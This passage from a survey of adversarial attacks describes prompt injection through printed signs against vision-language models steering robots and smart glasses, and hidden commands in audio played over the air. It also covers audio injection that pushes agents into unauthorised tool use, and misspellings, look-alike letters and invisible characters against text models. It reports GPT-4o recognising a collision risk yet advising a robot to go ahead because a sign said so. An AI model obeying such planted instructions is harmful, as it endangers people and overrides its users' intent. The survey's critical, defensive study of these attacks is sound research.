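For the physical test, Burbano and colleagues used a small robotic car with a camera. They parked a second robot in the car's way, so that the right command was to stop, and printed a sign telling the car to go ahead. GPT-4o chose to go ahead in 4.3% of cases without the sign, 87.8% with the sign on the other robot and 92.5% with the sign beside the route. For InternVL2.5, the figures in the same order were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%.

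They scored the model's commands on photographs taken from the robot, but they don't report how many. For the comparison, they removed the sign. A sign with harmless words would have been a better control, much as a blank patch is a better control for an adversarial patch. The increase for GPT-4o is so large that an unfamiliar object in view is unlikely to explain it, but this is less certain for InternVL2.5.

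In one example, GPT-4o wrote that the robot might hit something, but still recommended going ahead because the sign suggested that it was safe. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, but if these are accurate, GPT-4o treated the instruction as evidence about the scene, so the instruction worked partly as a label.

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, tested text that was more clearly an instruction. Their signs addressed the model by name and told it to abandon its task and give a fixed reply. No belief about the scene could justify obeying them. In a small preliminary test with four models, the command worked on two when it included no name, on none when it used the wrong name, and on all four when it used the right name.

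They ran more than 100 user requests on ten models in simulated streets and buildings. The attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time in most combinations of model and task, but between 16% and 35% of the time for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They then put printed commands on objects such as paper bags and drove a camera-equipped ground vehicle past them, indoors and outdoors. The six models tested on this vehicle followed the command 80% to 98% of the time.

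The attack's success depended heavily on viewpoint, although Ling and colleagues call it highly robust to such changes. From straight ahead, it worked 67% to 99% of the time, depending on the model, but at 60 degrees it worked only 3% to 31% of the time. Moving the sign from 1 metre to 5 metres away lowered the success rate from 81–99% to 5–36%. But a vehicle driving towards the sign will eventually get close to it, and obeying the command once may be enough, as with the false signs that commercial cars stored.

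Ling and colleagues also scored the attacks generously. They counted a success whenever the attacker's chosen word appeared in the reply, so a model that mentioned the word while refusing would count as fooled. Their tables don't include a success rate for the same scenes without a sign.

### The same model at 91% and at 5%

*Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test and reported much lower figures. It studied smart glasses, where the model advises a person instead of steering a machine. The researchers printed short instructions, placed them indoors and took more than 200 photographs with Meta's glasses. The tasks included telling the wearer which way the exit was and whether there were stairs ahead. GPT-5.2 scored the answers, and in the exit test a wrong direction counted as a successful attack only if the model did not attribute it to the sign.

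At 2 metres, GPT-4o followed the sign in 4.8% of cases in this study and in 91% in the vehicle tests by Ling and colleagues. Scoring probably accounts for some of the difference, but the tasks also differed, and the signs in the vehicle tests used the model's name. A success rate for GPT-4o is therefore of little use unless it is reported with the sign's wording, the task and the scoring rule.

More capable models were not safer. At 1 metre, the signs worked on the large Qwen3-VL-235B in 66.7% of cases and on the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 7.1%. A model that reads poorly may miss the instruction. But Claude Sonnet 4 followed the signs in only 14.3% of cases, so a model can read well without following what it reads.

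These differences also limit how far one result generalizes to other models. Ling and colleagues chose their wording with one open model and their positions with CLIP, without querying the systems they attacked, so their results do show transfer between models. Burbano and colleagues use "transferability" to mean success on new pictures, and they designed separate signs for GPT-4o and InternVL2.5. Many of the models in these tests, including GPT-4o, are several generations old.

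The attacks did not work equally well in every language. Ling and colleagues found that English commands worked 85% to 98% of the time, while Chinese commands worked 88% of the time on GPT-4o, 19% on GPT-4-turbo and 12% on the largest Llama model they tested. French and Spanish showed a similar spread. They attribute the gap to mostly English training data. Burbano and colleagues also misled DriveLM with signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, but they show only single examples.

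### Whether people would notice

Anyone who knows the language can read these signs, so an attacker has to rely on people not paying attention to them or not understanding their purpose. None of the studies measured how often that happens. Ling and colleagues asked ten volunteers how legible the text was, but not whether it looked suspicious. A board directing traffic to the left would look ordinary at a junction, but a paper bag that addresses a robot by name would look odd anywhere.

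Cao and colleagues try to make the text look as if it belongs by having a language model choose a suitable surface and an image generator draw matching letters. They acknowledge that this restricts the wording and position and may weaken the attack. Li and colleagues propose foreign languages and fluorescent ink that appears only under ultraviolet light, and they write that wearers don't notice such text. They report no test with wearers, and fluorescent ink gives off visible light when lit, so a person could see it when the camera does. A blind person relying on the glasses could not check any of these signs.

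### Blurring suspicious text

Burbano and colleagues discuss defences but did not measure any. Li and colleagues built a filter that finds text in the picture, uses a language model to score how likely each piece is to be a malicious instruction, and blurs anything that scores above 0.7. On questions about hazards such as stairs, the filter reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 15.3% for Qwen3-VL-235B and from 61.5% to 11.5% for GPT-4o. Nearly all the rates in this test are multiples of 1/26, so each was probably measured on about 26 photographs. The paper's abstract gives a maximum real-world success rate of 60%, which may be an average over tasks.

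The filter checks for instructions, so it might well miss a false label, such as a police department's name on a civilian car. Li and colleagues say the filter does little harm to ordinary use but give no figures. They also did not test an attacker who knows about the filter and words the sign to score below 0.7.

Ling and colleagues compared masking all text with masking only certain keywords. Masking all text gave the strongest protection but also removed the shop names and direction signs that a navigation system needs. Masking keywords kept more of those signs, but the attack often still worked because an attacker can avoid the listed words. They also tried telling the model to ignore text in the scene, which helped less than masking all text.

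### The detour sign

A system that ignored every instruction in view would fail at ordinary roadworks. Suppose a board at a junction directs traffic to the left. A road crew may have put it there because the street ahead has collapsed, or a prankster may have put up an exact copy. The car should turn left if the board is real and carry on if it is fake, but the photographs can be identical. A model that decides from the photograph alone gives the same answer in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong, however well it recognises what the photograph shows.

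The right response to a board with printed instructions for traffic depends on who put it up and whether they may direct traffic, whereas the correct label for a turtle doesn't depend on who painted its shell. Human drivers also have to judge whether a board is legitimate, and if they would follow a prankster's board too, it is a forgery rather than an adversarial example.

Requiring instructions to come from an approved source would work for a smart speaker in a household. Burbano and colleagues argue that it breaks down on public streets and in disaster zones, where a robot may have to follow someone it has never met. They propose that the robot should instead judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation and its mission. Applied to the board, that gives:

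| Who put up the board | Street to the left | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Road crew | Clear | Turn left |
| Road crew | People crossing | Wait, then turn left |
| Prankster | Clear | Carry straight on |
| Prankster | People crossing | Carry straight on |

Turning immediately is wrong when people are crossing, no matter who put up the sign, so a check on the action itself can prevent the worst outcome without determining who wrote the sign. Such a check could also have kept the robotic car from driving into the other robot. It would have had to be independent of the model that read the sign, because GPT-4o identified the risk of a collision and still advised going ahead.

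When the street is clear, the car needs to know who put up the board. Barriers, an official list of roadworks and the behaviour of other drivers would be useful evidence. The models that Ling and colleagues tested responded to their own names, which are poor evidence of authority because anyone who knows a name can print it.

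## Sound played through a loudspeaker in a room

An attacker can add a command to speech or music as faint noise that only a speech recogniser turns into words. Listeners might not notice it, whereas anyone who knows the language can read the printed signs that mislead robots. Researchers had hidden commands in audio files this way by early 2018, but those files stopped working when played over the air, meaning through a loudspeaker and into a microphone. The perturbations that survive playback have usually been audible.

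### How a recogniser turns sound into text

A sound file is a list of numbers, called samples, that trace how the air pressure at a microphone rises and falls. DeepSpeech, the recogniser in the best-known early attack, uses 16,000 samples per second. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes how DeepSpeech turns them into text. It cuts the sound into 50 frames per second and measures how strong each frame is at different frequencies. A neural network then processes the frames in order and gives each one a probability for every letter, for a space and for a "blank", which means no letter.

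A spoken letter usually lasts several frames, so the network produces far more symbols than the sentence has letters. DeepSpeech merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. If a dash stands for the blank, "hh-e-ll-lo" becomes "h-e-l-lo" and then "hello".

Many sequences shorten to the same phrase, and the phrase's probability is the sum of theirs. Suppose a clip has two frames. The first gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and the blank 0.4, and the second gives each of them 0.5. The phrase "a" can come from "aa" (0.3), "a-" (0.3) or "-a" (0.2), so its probability is 0.8. The negative logarithm of this sum is the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss:

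$$L_{\mathrm{CTC}}(x,t) = -\log \sum_{\pi \to t}\; \prod_i P_i(\pi_i \mid x)$$

Here x is the sound, t is the phrase, π is any sequence that shortens to t, and P_i is the probability that the network assigns to the symbol at frame i. The loss is low when the network assigns the phrase a high probability. Developers train the recogniser by lowering this loss for correct transcripts.

### Forcing a chosen transcript on a file

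Carlini and Wagner used the same loss but kept the network fixed and changed the sound. Their attack was white-box. They searched for a quiet perturbation δ that would make DeepSpeech transcribe the recording x as a phrase t of their choice:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c\, L_{\mathrm{CTC}}(x+\delta,\,t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau$$

The constant c sets the balance between keeping the perturbation quiet and making the attack succeed. dB_x(δ) is the size of the perturbation's largest sample relative to the recording's largest, in decibels, so −20 dB means a tenth as large and −40 dB a hundredth. The attack computed the gradient for every sample by backpropagating through the network and the frequency analysis, and took up to 5,000 small steps. Whenever it found a solution, it lowered the cap τ and continued until it could find no quieter one.

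The attack was tested on 100 speech recordings, with ten wrong target transcripts chosen at random for each. It produced the exact target transcript every time. The perturbation averaged −31 dB, or about 3% of the recording's peak, but reached −15 dB for some recordings. Generating one example took about an hour on a single graphics card.

The method also worked on classical music without speech, at −20 dB. Making DeepSpeech transcribe nothing was much easier and took less than −45 dB.

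Carlini and Wagner also tried the single-step fast gradient sign method, which could make DeepSpeech output wrong words but not a chosen phrase. Producing a chosen phrase is harder because the attacker has to control the output in every frame, while an error anywhere makes the transcript wrong.

### What a room does to the perturbation

These examples failed when played over the air. A microphone in a room receives the sound directly from the loudspeaker and then again as echoes from the walls, floor and furniture. The room impulse response, written h, is what the microphone would record after a single ideal click. Each sample of a sound acts like a click of a certain strength, so the microphone records many overlapping copies of h. Adding them up is a convolution:

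$$x_h(n) = \sum_m x(m)\, h(n-m)$$

Suppose a perturbation has two samples, (1, −0.5), and the room's response is (1, 0.5), meaning that an echo half as strong arrives one sample later. The first sample arrives as 1, and its echo as 0.5. The second sample, −0.5, arrives at the same time as that echo and cancels it. The second sample's own echo then arrives as −0.25. The microphone therefore records (1, 0, −0.25) instead of (1, −0.5).

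Real echoes last much longer. Reverberation time is how long a sound takes to fade by 60 dB. With a reverberation time of 0.42 seconds, which is short for an ordinary room, the echoes of one sample overlap with about the next 6,700 samples. The loudspeaker and microphone also strengthen some frequencies and weaken others.

Background noise is a further problem. The perturbation in Carlini and Wagner's average example is 31 dB quieter than the speech, which they compare to the difference between the ambient noise in a quiet room and a person talking. If the example is played at speaking volume, the perturbation is therefore about as loud as the room's background noise. In a test on audio files, random noise too faint to affect ordinary speech removed the chosen transcript. They could make an example withstand such noise, but only by making the perturbation about 10 dB louder, or three times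 as large.

### Optimising over many simulated rooms

An attacker who knew the room could compensate for its echoes. In the example, sending (1, −1, 0.5, −0.25, …), where each value after the second is half the size of the previous one and has the opposite sign, makes the microphone record exactly (1, −0.5). But this perturbation is larger and suits only that room.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, instead used expectation over transformation (EOT), the method behind the 3D-printed turtle, with rooms in place of camera views:

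$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{h\sim H}\big[L(f((x+\delta)*h),\,t)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_i|\delta_i| < \epsilon$$

The star is convolution, H is a distribution of room impulse responses, f is the recogniser and L is its loss. Their procedure had four steps:

1. They generated 1,000 imaginary rooms of different sizes and reverberation times, with the loudspeaker and microphone in different places, and had software compute each room's impulse response.
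2. At each optimisation step, they drew a room at random, convolved the altered recording with its response and gave the result to the recogniser. They then followed the gradient back through the room to the perturbation.
3. They lowered the cap ε for as long as the attack still worked in a single random room.
4. They raised the cap a little and continued until the attack worked in several random rooms at once.

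An attack on Lingvo, a speech recogniser from Google, was tested with 100 recordings in 100 simulated rooms not used to optimise the attack. Lingvo transcribed the exact target sentence 63% of the time. The Carlini and Wagner attack never worked in these rooms. Under the same conditions, Lingvo transcribed only 31% of ordinary recordings without error, so it was more reliable at producing the attack's target sentences than at transcribing real speech.

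### Hiding the perturbation beneath louder sounds

A volume cap applies equally to all parts of a recording, even though people hear some parts less clearly than others. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking. MP3 compression uses masking to discard detail that listeners won't miss. An attacker can use masking to hide a perturbation that would be audible elsewhere in the recording.

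Qin and colleagues divided each recording into overlapping windows of N = 2,048 samples, about an eighth of a second. For each frequency band k in a window, they estimated a masking threshold θ_x(k), the level below which the original sound hides anything added to it. The masking loss measures how far the perturbation's level p_δ(k) exceeds that threshold:

$$\ell_\theta(x,\delta) = \frac{1}{\lfloor N/2\rfloor + 1} \sum_{k=0}^{\lfloor N/2\rfloor} \max\{p_\delta(k) - \theta_x(k),\, 0\}$$

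Suppose there are only three bands, where the perturbation's levels are 40, 30 and 20 dB and the thresholds are 50, 25 and 10 dB. The excesses are 0, 5 and 10 dB, so the loss is their average, 5 dB. The loudest component adds nothing to the loss because the original sound hides it, and the quietest adds the most.

The full objective adds the masking loss, weighted by α, to the loss that forces the target transcript. Minimising both from the start worked poorly, because a large perturbation is hard to push below the thresholds. Qin and colleagues therefore first found a small perturbation that produced the target transcript. They then removed the volume cap and added the masking loss, raising α while the attack worked and lowering it when it failed. When given to the recogniser as audio files, all 1,000 examples produced the exact target sentence.

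Qin and colleagues tested whether people could hear the difference, using 80 online participants who wore headphones and could replay the clips. They left out the three participants who failed the check questions. The table also includes later tests on the versions built for many rooms.

| Version | Heard noise in a single clip | Picked the clean clip as the original | Judged it identical to the clean clip |
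|---|---|---|---|
| Clean recording | 19%, later 6% | 50% expected by chance | 85% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 66% | 82% | 24% |
| Masked, for files only | 23% | 66% | 76% |
| Built for many rooms | 100% | 97% | 5% |
| Built for many rooms and masked | 83% | 89% | 29% |

Listeners reported noise in the masked file about as often as in a clean recording, but when they could compare it with the original, they told the two apart more often than chance. The noise in the versions built for many rooms was easy to hear, even with masking. The rate at which listeners reported noise in clean clips fell from 19% to 6% in the later tests, probably because listeners who had just heard obvious noise stopped reporting faint noise. Rates from separate listening tests are therefore hard to compare.

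### Why robustness makes a perturbation audible

The two-sample example shows why the goals conflict. Suppose the first sample is 1 and the attack works if the second arrives as −0.5 or lower. If the attack is delivered as a file, a second sample of −0.5 is enough. For the attack to work in the room with the echo as well, the attacker has to send −1, which arrives as −0.5 there and as −1 in a room without echoes. The second sample has to be twice as large, and it would have to be larger still to work in a wider range of rooms.

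Echoes reveal the perturbation less than one might expect, because a room strengthens or weakens the speech and the perturbation by about the same factor at any given frequency. Qin and colleagues argue that a perturbation below the masking threshold before playback therefore stays roughly below it afterwards. The difficulty is finding a perturbation that is strong enough to survive playback but still below the threshold.

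Adding the masking loss to the examples built for many rooms left 19 in 100 unable to fool the recogniser in eight random rooms at once. The reported success rate fell from 63% to about 50%. If the 50% figure covers only the other 81, the rate over all 100 would be closer to 40%.

All these rooms were simulated. Qin and colleagues write that their examples did not fully work over the air, so they achieved the three properties named in their paper's title separately or only in part.

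### Imperio's tests in real rooms

Others had already played attacks through loudspeakers under easier conditions. Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, used masking against DeepSpeech. Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) report in *IMPERIO* that Szurley and Kolter tested only in an anechoic chamber, a room built to absorb echoes. Schönherr and colleagues wanted an attack that would work in ordinary rooms the attacker had never visited.

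They attacked Kaldi, which estimates a probability for each speech sound and then searches for the most likely sentence. As in the simulated tests, they put a convolution in front of the network. In each of up to 2,000 rounds, they drew a new simulated room and took ten gradient steps with it. The rooms were 2 to 15 metres long and wide, with reverberation times of up to a second.

They scored the attack by word error rate (WER). It counts the words that someone would have to substitute (S), delete (D) or insert (I) to correct a transcript, and divides by the number of words N in the reference text:

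$$\mathrm{WER} = 100\% \times \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

A low WER can mean that an attack succeeded or failed, depending on which transcript it is measured against. Suppose someone says "turn on the light", and the recogniser writes "turn of the night". The WER against the spoken words is 50%, a good result for an attacker who only wants errors. If the attacker wanted "open the front door", the WER against that target is 100%, and the attack has failed. Schönherr and colleagues measured against the target, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

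They ran their main tests in a laboratory of about 8 by 7 metres with adjustable echoes. The loudspeaker was about 3 metres from the microphone, judging by the positions they give, but they don't name either device. They made 20 examples for each setting, left out any too loud to play without distortion, and played the rest five times each. They also compared attacks that simulated a short stretch of echo with attacks that simulated a longer one.

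| Reverberation time | Simulating 512 samples of echo | Simulating 8,192 samples of echo |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 s | WER 42.2%, 5 of 20 perfect | WER 33.3%, 2 of 20 perfect |
| 0.51 s | WER 68.9%, 1 of 20 perfect | WER 42.0%, 2 of 20 perfect |
| 0.65 s | WER 91.6%, 0 of 20 perfect | WER 68.7%, 2 of 20 perfect |

Simulating more echo helped most where the room had more echo, but it also made the added noise louder. The original sound had about six times the power of the added noise with the short simulation and only about twice with the long one. With masking and the long simulation, the WER at 0.42 seconds rose from 33.3% to 69.6%, although two examples still worked perfectly. These results fit the conflict Qin and colleagues had found in simulation.

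In other rooms, an attack without masking had a WER of 40.0% (lecture room), 55.3% (meeting room) and 74.0% (office), with one or two perfect transcripts in each. The loudspeaker was 1.9 to 3.7 metres from the microphone. The WER rose when furniture or a wall blocked the direct path, but one example worked from outside the office, through an open door. In the laboratory, the WER generally rose, though not steadily, as the distance increased from 1 to 6 metres.

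Schönherr and colleagues argue that an attacker needs only one perfect example, and can make many and pick the best. This is reasonable, but the attacker must pick it before entering the victim's room. They don't report whether the examples that worked in one room also worked in another.

They also conclude that attacks built for rooms in general clearly outperform attacks fitted to the laboratory. This is true by average WER for speech, music and birdsong. But each approach produced a perfect transcript, which they call the requirement for a real attack, six times in 60.

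Schönherr and colleagues report no listening test, so it is unclear whether people noticed. They describe what remains audible as unstructured noise in which nobody could make out the command, but the noise might still make someone turn off the loudspeaker.

### Chosen words over the air in 2026

*Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) examines how audibility affects the attack's success against a newer recogniser, Wav2Vec2. Protopopov played the sound through a JBL Go 3 portable speaker and recorded it with a ThinkPad laptop's built-in microphone. He simulated over 700 rooms at once and filtered out frequencies that ordinary speakers and microphones handle poorly. He also shifted the sound randomly in time, because the recogniser's frames may not line up with the recording as they did during optimisation.

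Without masking, none of the ten playbacks produced the exact target phrase, and the word error rate was 44%. With a moderate masking weight, four of the ten did, and the word error rate fell to 9%. Removing the room simulation brought the success rate back to zero.

Masking seems to have made this attack more effective, which contradicts the earlier results, but extra optimisation time may explain the improvement. Protopopov raised the masking weight only after the attack had succeeded in every simulated room, so the masked version ran for 11.5 hours and the unmasked one for 1 hour. A fairer test would run both for 11.5 hours.

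Protopopov also played only one clip, ten times for each setting, and four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 17% to 69%. He doesn't report the distance or any result for clean playback. Listeners still heard the perturbation as noise, and making it quieter took so much computing time that he stopped.

### Wrong words over the air in 2026

An untargeted attack, which only has to cause a wrong transcript, is easier. Protopopov's unmasked clip never produced its target, but at a WER of 44% it almost certainly caused a wrong transcript each time, so it would probably have succeeded as an untargeted attack in all ten trials.

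Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, built an untargeted attack that adds no noise to the recording. A neural network first converts the speech into features that describe how it sounds. The attacker changes these features slightly, and a vocoder, a network that generates sound from features, produces a new recording:

$$x' = V(E(x) + \delta), \qquad \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\lVert E(x)\rVert} \le 0.1$$

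E is the network that extracts the features and V is the vocoder. The attacker chooses δ so that Whisper-small, an openly available recogniser, gives the correct transcript a low probability. A penalty discourages jittery speech and high-pitched artefacts.

On audio files, this attack raised Whisper-small's WER from 4.75% to 75.43%, measured against the words actually spoken. The same files gave a WER of 52.96% on Whisper-large and about 40% on two recognisers of a different design. They also worked on versions of Whisper-small with defences against added noise, where most other attacks lost much of their effect.

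For the physical test, Liao and colleagues played 100 English utterances from three speakers through a loudspeaker indoors and recorded them on smartphones. The word error rate was 7.45% for the clean recordings and 78.23% for the altered ones.

The clean playback is a necessary control. A poor loudspeaker or an echoing room can cause wrong words by itself, so without the 7.45% nobody could tell how much of the 78.23% came from the attack. The control matters less when the attacker chooses the target sentence, because an ordinary echo doesn't turn "good morning" into a particular command, but it still helps explain failures. Schönherr and colleagues don't report how well Kaldi transcribed clean speech in their most echoing rooms, so some of their attacks may have failed because Kaldi could hardly transcribe any speech there.

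Liao and colleagues could have added another control by playing speech that had gone through the vocoder without an attack. In a similar test on audio files, they removed the part of the objective that causes errors, and the WER was only 6.6%, so the vocoder was not the cause of the errors.

Liao and colleagues also had ten volunteers transcribe the altered speech. The volunteers' word error rate was 5.47%, close to the recogniser's own rate on clean files. When they heard both versions, the volunteers judged 86% of the altered clips indistinguishable from the originals. But Liao and colleagues don't report how often volunteers heard a difference between two identical clips, which Qin and colleagues had measured at 15%.

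The physical test provides little evidence about attacks from across a room. The phone faced the loudspeaker, which played at a fixed volume, and Liao and colleagues don't give the distance. They leave other distances, rooms, volumes and background noise to future work. Moving the phone away from the loudspeaker weakens the direct sound much more than the echoes, and a television or a conversation could drown out a subtle change while leaving loud speech intelligible.

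### Passing as another speaker

Some systems check who is speaking instead of what they say. A bank might compare a caller's voice with a stored sample and accept the caller if the similarity score reaches a threshold τ. An attacker wants the system to accept one person's voice as another's.

Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, define a successful playback attack by two conditions:

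$$f(x_e,\, o(x_v)) < \tau \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(x_e,\, o(x_v+\delta)) \ge \tau$$

Here x_e is the stored sample, x_v is the attacker's recording, f is the similarity score, and o stands for playing a sound and recording it again. The first condition requires the system to reject x_v when someone plays it without the perturbation, so the definition includes the clean control.

The attack is targeted, but it only has to push one score past a threshold, whereas an attack meant to produce a chosen sentence has to get every word right. Their success rates therefore can't be compared directly.

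The AdvSV 2.0 dataset contains 628,000 samples and covers eight speaker verification models, three playback devices and three recording devices. The accompanying attack method uses a neural network trained to imitate the whole process of playing and recording, instead of computing echoes from a description of a room. Optimising the perturbation through this network raised the success rate by an average of 17.8 percentage points, to at least 33.5%.

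Wang and colleagues also trained a detector only on genuine speech, so it doesn't require knowledge of the attack. When it is set so that its two error rates are equal, it misses 11.2% of attacks and wrongly flags 11.2% of genuine recordings. A bank would probably find that many false alarms hard to accept, since nearly all of its callers are genuine.

### Audio-language models

Audio-language models take in sound and text and can answer questions about a recording or act on a spoken request. Some can also search the web or send email, so a hidden instruction could trigger those actions as well as spoil a transcript. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, tested this with an attack they call AudioHijack. The attacker alters a recording, such as a meeting or a song, that someone else will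 later give to the model. The attacker doesn't know what that user will ask.

To deal with this, Chen and colleagues optimised each recording over 100 different user requests and tested it on 100 others. They also rewarded changes that made the model attend more to the recording than to the request. On 13 open models, average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. The attack mostly failed on one older model, SpeechGPT.

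They disguised the change as room echo, so the altered recording should sound as if it was made in a slightly echoing room. They cut the recording into pieces of about 0.2 seconds and convolved each with its own short impulse response, adjusted from that of a real room to produce the attack. They did not compare this method with psychoacoustic masking, because earlier work had found that simple filtering removes masked perturbations. A recogniser loses no speech by discarding sounds that people can't hear, and Schönherr and colleagues had proposed a defence based on this idea.

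Chen and colleagues call the attack imperceptible, but they tested it with numerical measures of sound quality, not with listeners. They compared the altered recordings with versions of the originals that already had an echo, so the figures don't show whether a user would notice the echo itself. Many recordings have echoes, so a user who noticed one might well not find it suspicious.

They then attacked three commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral AI with recordings that had already worked on a related open model. Depending on the misbehaviour, 52% to 98% of the recordings worked on the two agents closest to the open models, and 14% to 65% worked on a larger Mistral agent. Attempts to trigger unauthorised tool use succeeded 41% to 65% of the time across the three agents.

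Chen and colleagues appear to have supplied all of this audio as files, either to models on their own computers or to the agents through an online interface. They report no playback through a loudspeaker and leave tests on phones and smart speakers to future work. AudioHijack's success rates therefore can't be compared with the over-the-air results. A room would add its own echoes, which would distort the ones shaped for the attack, and a person speaking at the same time could drown them out.

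The attack can still be dangerous when the audio reaches the model as a file instead of through a loudspeaker. People already upload recordings for a model to summarise, and an agent may fetch audio from a web page without anybody listening to it first.

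## Misspellings, look-alike letters and invisible characters

Text usually reaches a model exactly as the attacker typed it, unlike sound, which the room distorts before it reaches a recogniser. An attacker who changes single characters relies on human readers either correcting the change without effort or not seeing it.

### How one character changes the tokens

A language model receives text as numbers rather than as letters or words. Software called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and gives the model a number for each. During training, the model learns a vector for every number. Common words usually have their own token, and the tokeniser splits rarer ones into fragments.

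Suppose a tokeniser stores "beautiful" as a single token, which probably appeared in many favourable reviews in the training data. Swapping two letters gives "beuatiful", which the tokeniser splits into "be", "ua", "ti" and "ful". None of these tokens has much to do with beauty, and the model has rarely or never processed them in this order. Older word-level models can't split words into smaller tokens, so they replace every word outside their vocabulary with the same "unknown" token.

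### Choosing which letter to change

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked a classifier that processed news articles letter by letter and sorted them into four topics. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 allows 200 × 69 = 13,800 single replacements, and testing each one would be slow. HotFlip is a white-box attack that estimates the effect of all of them from one gradient computation. The classifier represents each character as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the letter. Replacing letter a with letter b moves the 1, which changes the loss J by roughly

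$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

where x⁽ᵃ⁾ and x⁽ᵇ⁾ are the entries for the two letters at that position. Suppose the gradient at the end of "mood" is 0.2 for "d", 0.4 for "t" and 0.9 for "P". Then "moot" would raise the loss by about 0.2 and "mooP" by about 0.7, so the attack picks "mooP". HotFlip also forbids replacements that produce a word in the classifier's vocabulary, because these are more likely to change the meaning. In a real example, "mooP" alone moved a story about optimism in Soweto from World, at 57% confidence, to Science/Technology, at 95%.

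A black-box attacker has no access to the classifier's gradients, so Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, measured each word's importance by deleting it and recording how far the classifier's confidence fell. Starting with the most important word, they tried five edits: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with a similar-looking or nearby one, and substituting a related word. They kept whichever edit lowered the confidence most. They also required the vectors that a sentence encoder produced for the original and altered texts to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.

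Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, tried every permitted edit until one worked. They changed only the inner letters of words, because people can usually read words whose inner letters are jumbled, and they skipped common function words and any word shorter than four letters. One edit per review cut the accuracy of BERT, a language model from 2018, from 90.3% to 45.8%, and two edits cut it to 24.6%.

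A word-level model was less accurate than BERT on clean reviews (79.2%), but its accuracy was still 58.6% after one edit. Such a model converts most misspellings of "beautiful" to the same "unknown" token, so the attacker has few distinct inputs to try. BERT splits each misspelling into different pieces, so the attacker has many more chances to find one that causes an error.

All three teams checked their altered texts with people:

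| Study | Effect on the models | Readers correct on originals | Readers correct on altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebrahimi and colleagues | 98.2% success on one news classifier | 87.5% | 85.7% |
| Li and colleagues | 65.7–100% success on ten sentiment systems | 95.5% | 94.9% |
| Pruthi and colleagues | BERT's accuracy cut from 90.3% to 45.8% | 49 of 50 | 48 of 50 |

These models are long out of date, but the reading tests still show what the researchers meant by preserving the meaning. Readers chose a topic, a sentiment or whether a comment was toxic, so the tests measured whether the label stayed the same, not whether the full meaning did. Li and colleagues also asked readers to mark anything suspicious. The readers found 30% of the errors the attack added and 38% of those already in the text, so the added errors were no more noticeable than ordinary ones.

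### Four changes to the encoding

A computer stores text as a sequence of numbers under a standard called Unicode, and different sequences can look the same on a screen. Criminals used this before researchers studied it. *Fall of Giants* (2021) describes phishing emails from 2018 that hid characters of zero width inside malicious links to get past Microsoft's filters. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, tested four kinds of change:

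- *Invisible characters.* The attacker inserts a character that takes up no space, such as the zero-width space.
- *Look-alikes, or homoglyphs.* The attacker replaces a letter with one that looks the same, such as the Latin "a" with the Cyrillic "а". With that one change, Google Translate rendered "paypal" in Russian as "папа", or "dad".
- *Reordering.* Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, so Unicode has control characters that set the direction of the text. An attacker can store "4321" and have the screen show "1234". A request to send money to account 1234 came out in French with account 4321.
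- *Deletion.* The attacker adds a letter followed by a backspace, which removes it from the display but not from the stored text. Copying from a screen usually leaves out the deleted letter, so the attacker has to submit the stored text directly.

The black-box attack began with 32 random sets of up to five changes each and improved them over as many as ten rounds by querying the model. It targeted five open models and three commercial services used to translate text, detect toxic comments, judge whether one sentence follows from another, find names, or recognise emotions.

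In one example, a model translated the sentence "And I think about my father" into French with one invisible character after the "a" in "about". The output contained the phrase "un bout de course", so the model had evidently processed "a" and "bout" separately. When "about" was left whole and invisible characters were placed after "think" and after the "t" in "father", the translation mentioned "ma masse adipeuse", or "my fatty mass". With five invisible characters, the output was mostly the word "Et" repeated dozens of times. The sentence's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell from 100 to 19.3 after one change and to 0.9 after five.

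Look-alike letters, reordering and deletion worked to some extent on all eight systems. Invisible characters had no effect on the models for toxicity, names and emotions, perhaps because their tokenisers discard them. In the sentence-comparison task, targeted attacks with five changes produced the attacker's chosen answer up to 80.0% of the time, compared with about 33% expected without any change. The rate was 79.6% when the attacker saw only the model's answer and not its confidence.

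Search engines were vulnerable too. A Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, but adding 250 invisible characters reduced this to none. In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues later used such changes to manipulate the results of specific searches on Google and Bing.

### What edit distance misses

A cap on edit distance, the number of single-character edits between two texts, is the usual way to enforce overlap with the original. Swapping two letters counts as two edits. The number doesn't reflect what happens to the meaning:

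| Change | Edit distance | What a reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| "The bridge is now open" to "The bridge is not open" | 1 | The opposite statement |
| "friend" to "fiend" | 1 | A different word |
| "paypal" with one Cyrillic letter | 1 | The same word |
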